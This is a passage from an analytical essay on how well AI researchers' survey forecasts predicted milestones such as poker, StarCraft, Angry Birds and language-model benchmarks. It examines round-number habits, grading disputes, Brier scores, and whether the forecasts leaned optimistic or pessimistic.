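The individual dates suggest that much of this pattern comes from researchers choosing between two round numbers. In Alexander's table, the 2016 forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks, and the 2022 forecast was exactly five years for 16 tasks, including poker. Eight tasks went from ten years to five, which moved their dates by only one year, from 2026 to 2027. Another five stayed at exactly five or ten years, so their dates moved by the full six. The median shift of three years therefore does not mean that the typical researcher moved each date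 by half of the six years that had passed.

Someone with a good but vague sense of the future will also say "five years" rather than "four and a half", so round numbers don't prove that a forecaster was thoughtless. But such a forecast is too coarse to separate a task due in three years from one due in seven, and for poker that difference decides whether the forecast looks right.

The people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 provide a more direct test. Nine of them forecast when AI would translate as well as an untrained bilingual person, and their median wait rose from five years in 2016 to ten in 2019. Across 58 pairs of fixed-probabilities forecasts on various tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that people gave longer waits in 2019 (p = 0.04). The new wording may explain some of the increase, because achieving something in public takes longer than becoming able to do it. Still, people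 who remembered and stood by their old dates would have given shorter waits in 2019.

Other answers in the surveys contradict a strict version of the customary-distance theory. The combined forecast for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. The wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. The dates for the 32 smaller tasks also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, by one year on average. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, so researchers seem to revise their answers after news that everyone in the field has heard.

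Habit also cannot explain the whole poker shift if we take the medians at face value. If respondents had simply answered "three years" out of habit, the 2022 median would have been 2025, but it was 2027. The extra two years could be chance, because the 2016 sample was small, or the 2016 group may have known something about poker that the 2022 group did not.

### Did they know about Pluribus?

A researcher who knew about Pluribus and thought it met the description should have answered zero years. Alexander reports that a few respondents did answer zero for milestones that AI had already reached. The median of five years for poker shows only that fewer than half did so, since it would be the same whether 2% or 40% had answered zero.

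People sometimes answer zero years for things no program has done. At least one person did so for poker in 2016, before any program had beaten professionals at the no-limit game. In 2019, at least one of 19 people gave zero years for a 90% chance that a program would beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, which none had done. A few zeros for poker in 2022 would therefore be weak evidence that the people who gave them had heard of Pluribus, though a clear rise since 2016 would be much stronger evidence.

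Many respondents may well have forgotten Pluribus or never heard of it, because poker is a small specialty within machine learning. According to Grace and colleagues, the median respondent to the 2023 survey had worked in their area for five years. About half had started around 2018 or later, so many were probably students or newcomers when Pluribus was in the news.

Details get lost even among people who study these milestones closely. Zhang and colleagues, for example, wrongly describe AlphaStar as using video input.

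Alexander also considers whether respondents found it so strange to see a task AI had already done in a survey about the future that they assumed they had misunderstood it. He tests this with tasks that AI had not yet done when the survey closed but did soon afterwards. His three judges decided that ChatGPT, released a few months later, met five of the milestones. The researchers had expected these to take five, four, five, ten and nine years. The median for all 32 tasks was five years, so the researchers had not singled out these five as nearly done.

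This result makes the strangeness of the poker question a less likely explanation, because researchers gave similar answers to ordinary questions. The test was harsher than it first appears, since tasks only months away already counted as feasible. By the judges' ruling, the right answer for all five ChatGPT tasks was zero. But respondents could not have read about a product that did not exist yet, whereas the Pluribus paper had been public for three years. The ChatGPT tasks therefore show that researchers had little sense of what was about to happen, but not how many knew what had already happened.

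In a similar case, respondents to the 2019 survey gave even odds that AI would beat professional testers at all Atari games by 2024. About six months later, DeepMind announced Agent57. Zhang and colleagues count it as meeting that milestone, but Alexander's table does not.

### Did they read the question literally?

Some respondents may have known about Pluribus and still considered the question open because the program had never played in a tournament or at a full table. That is a fair reading of "win the World Series of Poker", but it does not naturally lead to an answer of five years. A large lab could probably have closed that gap within a year, so respondents who knew about Pluribus and read the question literally should have answered zero or one.

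The exception is someone who took "win" to mean winning reliably, which luck makes impossible in a single tournament, and who should therefore have answered "never" or a very large number of years. Grace and colleagues kept such answers and entered "never" as 100 million years in the 2023 data, so a cluster of them would be easy to find.

A literal reading of the question better explains the StarCraft answers. No program had beaten the best players when given a video of the screen, so a respondent who knew about AlphaStar could still have forecast a future date for the task. The 2022 group was right that it had not yet been done, but the group's date of 2025 has also passed without a public success.

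A future survey could separate the three explanations by changing what respondents see. One randomly chosen group could read a sentence about Pluribus before answering. Another could get a question about beating professionals at six-player hold'em, which Pluribus undoubtedly did. For each explanation, the table shows the typical answer to expect if that explanation is the main cause.

| Change to the survey | Customary distance | Did not know the result | Read the question literally |
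|---|---|---|---|
| Mention Pluribus first | Stays near five years | Falls to about zero | Stays near five years |
| Ask about six-player hold'em instead | Stays near five years | Stays near five years | Falls to about zero |
| Do both | Stays near five years | Falls to about zero | Falls to about zero |

Existing data could provide part of the answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the anonymised responses, including about 250 for poker. If many respondents answered zero years and some gave very long times, that would suggest they were informed but disagreed about the wording. A single cluster around five years would suggest that they did not know and picked a round number.

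I think this last combination is the most likely. Ignorance makes habit more likely, because a person who doesn't know where a field stands has little except a customary number to go on. A minority of the poker answers probably came from reading the question literally.

### What this implies for the 2016 poker forecast

A researcher who habitually says "three years" predicts 2019 only when asked in 2016. The same answer would have been three years too early in 2013, and in 2022 it would have predicted something that had already happened. The later surveys show that researchers often do give the same number of years whenever they are asked, which makes a lucky match in 2016 more plausible than that survey alone would suggest.

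The 2016 respondents gave poker the shortest median wait of all 32 tasks in Alexander's table, where many tasks got ten years, and it was also the first task that AI completed. A random pick would have had a 1 in 32 chance of being right. The respondents had good reason to rank poker early, since professionals had only narrowly beaten Claudico a year before. In 2022, with no such match in recent memory, poker's median wait was the same as that of 15 other tasks and longer than that of six.

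However, the researchers ranked some tasks poorly. In 2016 they expected Angry Birds in a median of four years, almost as soon as poker, and Zhang and colleagues' method puts it slightly sooner. In 2022 they expected it before any other task, in two years, and AI still hadn't done it when Alexander graded the list in 2023. Alexander also found almost no correlation (0.1 to 0.2) between the order in which researchers in the 2022 survey expected AI to complete the tasks and the order in which it did.

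The 2016 respondents deserve some credit for seeing that poker was close, but very little for the exact year. With much the same knowledge, their typical answer could have been five years, which graders would have called two years too pessimistic.

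## Were the forecasts too optimistic or too pessimistic?

The poker and StarCraft forecasts look years too pessimistic if beating strong professionals is enough, and years too optimistic if a program must publicly do exactly what the survey described. Two milestones are too few to show whether the researchers were generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. Across all 32 milestones, their errors in each direction roughly balanced by 2023, but AI had progressed more slowly than they expected at games and faster at language.

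### Both games in one table

The table compares each reading with two 50% dates. The fixed-probabilities median is June 2019 for poker and June 2021 for StarCraft, and the survey paper's combined estimate is January 2020 for poker and June 2022 for StarCraft.

| Game | What counts as meeting the milestone | When | Error against the median | Error against the combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
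| Poker | Beating specialists at two-player hold'em | January 2017 | Too pessimistic by 2.4 years | Too pessimistic by 3 years |
| Poker | Six-player success being feasible | July 2018 at the latest | Too pessimistic by at least 11 months | Too pessimistic by at least 1.5 years |
| Poker | Six-player success in public | July 2019 | Too optimistic by 1 month | Too pessimistic by 6 months |
| Poker | Success in full-table tournaments in public | Apparently not by December 2026 | Too optimistic by at least 7.5 years | Too optimistic by at least 6.9 years |
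| StarCraft 2 | Beating a strong professional | December 2018 | Too pessimistic by 2.5 years | Too pessimistic by 3.5 years |
| StarCraft 2 | Grandmaster level | October 2019 | Too pessimistic by 1.7 years | Too pessimistic by 2.7 years |
| StarCraft 2 | The full task being feasible | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| StarCraft 2 | The full task done in public | Apparently not by December 2026 | Too optimistic by at least 5.5 years | Too optimistic by at least 4.5 years |

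By the loosest standard, which counts any win over strong professionals, the poker and StarCraft forecasts were both about two and a half years too pessimistic. By the strictest, which requires a public demonstration of the task exactly as worded, both were more than five years too optimistic.

Alexander's verdict that the poker forecast was exactly right and the StarCraft forecast too optimistic comes from reading the StarCraft question more strictly. The judges accepted six-player games outside any tournament as good enough for the World Series of Poker, but required wins over the very best players in StarCraft. The wording gives some support for this, because only the StarCraft description specifies the opponents and the win rate.

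I think it is fairest to judge both forecasts by feasibility, which is what the survey question was about. By that standard, the poker forecast was too pessimistic by at least 11 months, and nobody can say which way the StarCraft forecast erred.

### Scores after ten years

June 2026 is a convenient date for scoring these forecasts because it needs no interpolation. The fixed-years group gave a probability for exactly that date, and the other group's median 90% date for StarCraft falls on it. If AI had not met the StarCraft milestone by then, the Brier scores are

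(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

For poker, the fixed-probabilities group had already reached 90% in December 2021, so its probability for June 2026 was 90% or more.

| Verdict in June 2026 | Fixed-probabilities group | Fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|
| Poker met | 0.01 or less | 0.09 |
| Poker not met | 0.81 or more | 0.49 |
| StarCraft met | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| StarCraft not met | 0.81 | 0.49 |

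In 2023, Alexander and Levermore both ruled that the poker milestone had been met and the StarCraft one had not. On those verdicts, the two groups' scores average about 0.41 and 0.29, both worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If a lab could have built the StarCraft program by June 2026, the averages drop to 0.01 and 0.09, which are excellent. Nobody can check whether a lab could have done this, so it is unclear which scores are right.

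The Brier score is also unaffected by when a milestone was met, as long as it was before the deadline. A poker forecast gets the same score whether AI met the milestone in 2017 or in 2019, so a forecast can score well here even if it was years too pessimistic.

### Why two milestones cannot show a lean

If a forecaster is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic, each milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after its 50% date. With two independent milestones, both would arrive early 25% of the time, both late 25% of the time, and one early and one late 50% of the time, so none of these results would be surprising.

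If a pessimistic forecaster's milestones arrive early 70% of the time, two milestones will both arrive early 49% of the time (0.7²), compared with 25% for an unbiased forecaster. Two early arrivals would therefore only about double the odds that the forecaster is a pessimist. It would take five in a row to make an unbiased forecaster an unlikely explanation, since an unbiased forecaster would have such a run only about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

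Even that is generous, because poker and StarCraft are not independent. Both games involve hidden information, and a few research groups did nearly all the work on them. Anything that made respondents misjudge one game, such as the excitement over AlphaGo that spring, could have made them misjudge the other.

### Counting early and late milestones

Alexander graded all 32 milestones in 2023 and counted six errors in each direction, which he took as a sign of no consistent lean. His own table gives a slightly different count. Six milestones did arrive early:

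- building a 3D model of a scene from a short video
- transcribing speech
- writing simple Python code
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no definite answer
- explaining a program's moves in a game

But eight milestones were late. AI met three of them within about a year after the 50% date: grouping unfamiliar images, sorting long lists of numbers and answering factoid questions. The other five were still unmet after their dates had passed: phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, folding laundry, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training. Translation, due in 2023, might also be late.

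A six-to-eight split is still what one would expect if the forecasts leaned toward neither optimism nor pessimism. Fourteen coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 79% of the time.

The year of the count matters more. All six early milestones had a median 50% date of 2026, while the eight late ones were due by 2022. In 2023, a milestone due in 2026 could already count as early but not yet as late. Fifteen milestones had that date, so nine were still undecided. The date has now passed, so each of the nine counts as either early or late. Nobody seems to have regraded the whole list since.

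Alexander also reports that the researchers' 90% forecasts failed only once, on Angry Birds. Only three of the 32 milestones (Angry Birds, poker and grouping images) had a median 90% date that had already passed. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time would miss at least one of three about 27% of the time, so one miss is not alarming, but the record is also very little evidence of accuracy.

### Levermore's score for the whole list

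Levermore's Brier score of 0.21 accounts for how confident the researchers were, unlike a count of milestones that arrived early or late. He rounded the forecasts for December 2021 down to 90% for poker, 50% for seven milestones, 10% for 20 and 0% for the remaining four.

The seven milestones at 50% each add 0.25 to the total whatever happens, and the four at 0% add nothing as long as they remain unmet. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the 20 milestones at 10% AI has met. If it has met six, the score is

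(0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 6 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.01) / 32 ≈ 0.21,

which matches Levermore's. If it has met five, the score is 0.19, his figure before he changed his mind about programs that explain their moves.

One objection is that the verdicts are subjective. Changing the verdict on a milestone forecast at 10% from unmet to met adds 0.025 to the score, so two such changes would raise it to 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Alexander's verdicts, made with the help of three judges, count seven of the 20 milestones as met and give a score of 0.24, but they are not fully consistent. The table for the 2016 survey lists the 3D scene task as met in 2021, while the table for the 2022 survey lists it as unmet. Without this task, the score returns to 0.21.

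Rounding down misstates what the researchers believed, but this has little effect on the total score. Interpolating between the medians of all 32 milestones, with the same verdicts as in Alexander's first table, improves the score from 0.24 to 0.22. The gain is small because interpolation raises the probabilities given to milestones that were missed as well as those that were met. For Angry Birds, it raises the forecast from 50% to 80%.

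Levermore also tested directly for a lean. He recalculated the score as if the researchers had expected every milestone later, or sooner, by a factor of 1.5. If they had been too optimistic overall, longer waits should have improved the score. Both changes made it worse. The same thing happens with Alexander's verdicts, whichever way one treats the dates between the medians:

| Waits used | Brier score, rounding down | Brier score, interpolating |
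|---|---|---|
| As the researchers gave them | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times as long | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Divided by 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

This is the best evidence that the researchers did not lean strongly toward optimism or pessimism overall, at least for the first five or six years. The differences are modest, though, and changing a few verdicts could reverse some of them.

### Slower at games, faster at language

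Forecasts that are balanced overall can still contain large errors that cancel out. Levermore found that progress in playing games had fallen behind the forecasts, and sorting the milestones by type shows how far. The sum of the interpolated probabilities in each group is the number of milestones that the researchers' answers implied would be met by December 2021. The last column uses Alexander's verdicts from 2023, which are reasonable to compare with the 2021 figures because a task that a lab completed in 2022 was probably feasible a year earlier.

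| Type of milestone | Milestones | Expected | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Language, speech and code | 13 | 3.0 | 7 |
| Robots | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Everything else | 9 | 2.1 | 3 |
| All | 32 | 9.2 | 11 |

Poker is the one success. If the outcomes of the seven games were independent, forecasts this high would produce one success or none only about 4% of the time. However, with only seven games, a single verdict matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues would also count the milestone for all Atari games, which would bring the total to two.

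The language milestones are even less independent. Judging by Alexander's dates, ChatGPT met four of the seven at once. The researchers mostly made one mistake about language rather than seven separate ones. They failed to foresee that a single kind of program would soon do all these things.

The poker and StarCraft forecasts are therefore not representative of the survey. The researchers look too optimistic about AI if you check only the games, and too pessimistic if you check only the language tasks.

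### Milestones that few labs tried to reach

Progress in games was slow partly because few large labs worked on them. AI Impacts tried to exclude this factor from its survey by telling respondents, after defining "feasible", to "Ignore the question of whether they would choose to." But graders mostly see what labs chose to do, so a correct forecast about a task that nobody attempts looks too optimistic. No similar problem makes forecasts look too pessimistic, so grading by public results biases the verdict towards "too optimistic".

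StarCraft fits this explanation. Almost all the progress towards the milestone came during the three years of DeepMind's project, which the company announced after the survey closed. The researchers' 50% date of June 2021 was well after the project ended.

Angry Birds is a more extreme case. Players use a catapult to knock down block towers, and the survey's milestone was a program that plays new levels better than the best humans. Grace and colleagues' combined estimate was an even chance within three years, sooner than for poker. The median date for a 90% chance was June 2022, and the fixed-years group put the chance at 90% by June 2026.

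The people who worked on programs to play Angry Birds were mostly academics and students at an annual competition. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High* reports that a student team came second in 2018. According to *Angry AI Birds*, a December 2022 blog post that quotes the organisers, no program based on deep learning had reached the semi-finals, and none of the best programs came close to good human players. Most looked for a good shot with the current bird and did not plan ahead.

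General-purpose models have since played the game too. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 of them a screenshot of each of 34 levels and asked for the angle and power of every shot. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cleared 14 levels, compared with 22 for a human player and six for a program that shot at random. The models often failed to predict how one bird's impact would change the structure for the next.

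These models are more than a year old, and nobody had trained them for Angry Birds, so the result shows little about what a dedicated project could do in 2026. But no program seems to have publicly beaten the best human players by December 2026. On that basis, the 90% forecast for June 2026 scores 0.81, as badly as the StarCraft forecast.

Whether a forecast looks too optimistic can depend on whether researchers keep working on the problem. In 2022, DeepMind introduced a program for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot identify the opponent's pieces. Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos, a program from four American universities, has beaten a four-time world champion by 15 games to one, with four draws. Its main advantage was a second neural network that estimates what the hidden pieces are, which lets the program search the likely positions.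 If research had stopped after 2022, a forecast that AI would beat the champion by 2026 would have looked too optimistic.

Lack of effort can also be used to excuse any failed forecast. The claim that a lab could have succeeded needs evidence, and the evidence differs between the two unmet milestones, StarCraft and Angry Birds. AlphaStar had come close to the best StarCraft players before DeepMind stopped. The Angry Birds programs had competed for years without coming close to good players, which suggests that the game was harder than the researchers thought. A leading lab could probably master Angry Birds within a year now, but I doubt this was 90% certain in June 2022.

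Effort also includes good ideas, so a forecaster has to guess which problems will attract people who have them, as well as which will attract large budgets. Pluribus needed very little computing power, but it depended on a better way to search, which the field had lacked.

### Forecasts of language-model progress

By contrast, the largest labs compete to improve language models and publish their scores on standard tests. Forecasters have often underestimated how much these models would improve.

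In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI would reach on such tests in each of the next four years. On one test, a set of mathematics competition problems called MATH, the forecasters expected a score of about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes such results as falling in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

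The second year's forecasts were mixed. Steinhardt now made his own, and both his forecasts and the combined ones on Metaculus were well calibrated, so people who had seen the first surprise could evidently correct for it. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 70%, slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's range. Forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, again underestimated progress. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions, was 72.5%, and the result a year later was 86.4%.

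A larger tournament in 2022 points the same way. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects and others superforecasters, meaning people with excellent records on forecasts of many kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. Here are the average probabilities they gave to the results that AI went on to achieve:

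| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture by 2024 than the world achieved. The Forecasting Research Institute's results therefore show that they underestimated AI on these four questions, not that they were pessimistic about technology in general.

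More recent forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores on five tests a year ahead. Most of them were early in their careers and expected rapid progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
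| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. A one-year forecast is easier than a five-year one, and people who already expect fast progress are less likely to underestimate it. Still, these results show that forecasters don't always underestimate AI.

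People forecasting Cybench scores had to predict what companies would choose to report as well as what their models could do. Some expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might make their models look dangerous. Epoch AI suggests that this is one reason the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Graders of the StarCraft forecast have the reverse problem, because they must infer what AI could do from what labs chose to do.

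The same group erred in both directions within one survey about one year. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Respondents to the 2016 survey greatly underestimated progress on one milestone, matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. AI Impacts lists a median 50% date of 2051, 35 years away, and a median chance of 5% by June 2026. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Olympiad is for school students, but the contests are similar enough that a leading lab could almost certainly have reached the Putnam standard within another year. If so, the 50% date was about 25 years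 too late, and the 5% forecast scores (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90. That is worse than the 0.81 for the StarCraft forecast if AI has not met the StarCraft milestone.
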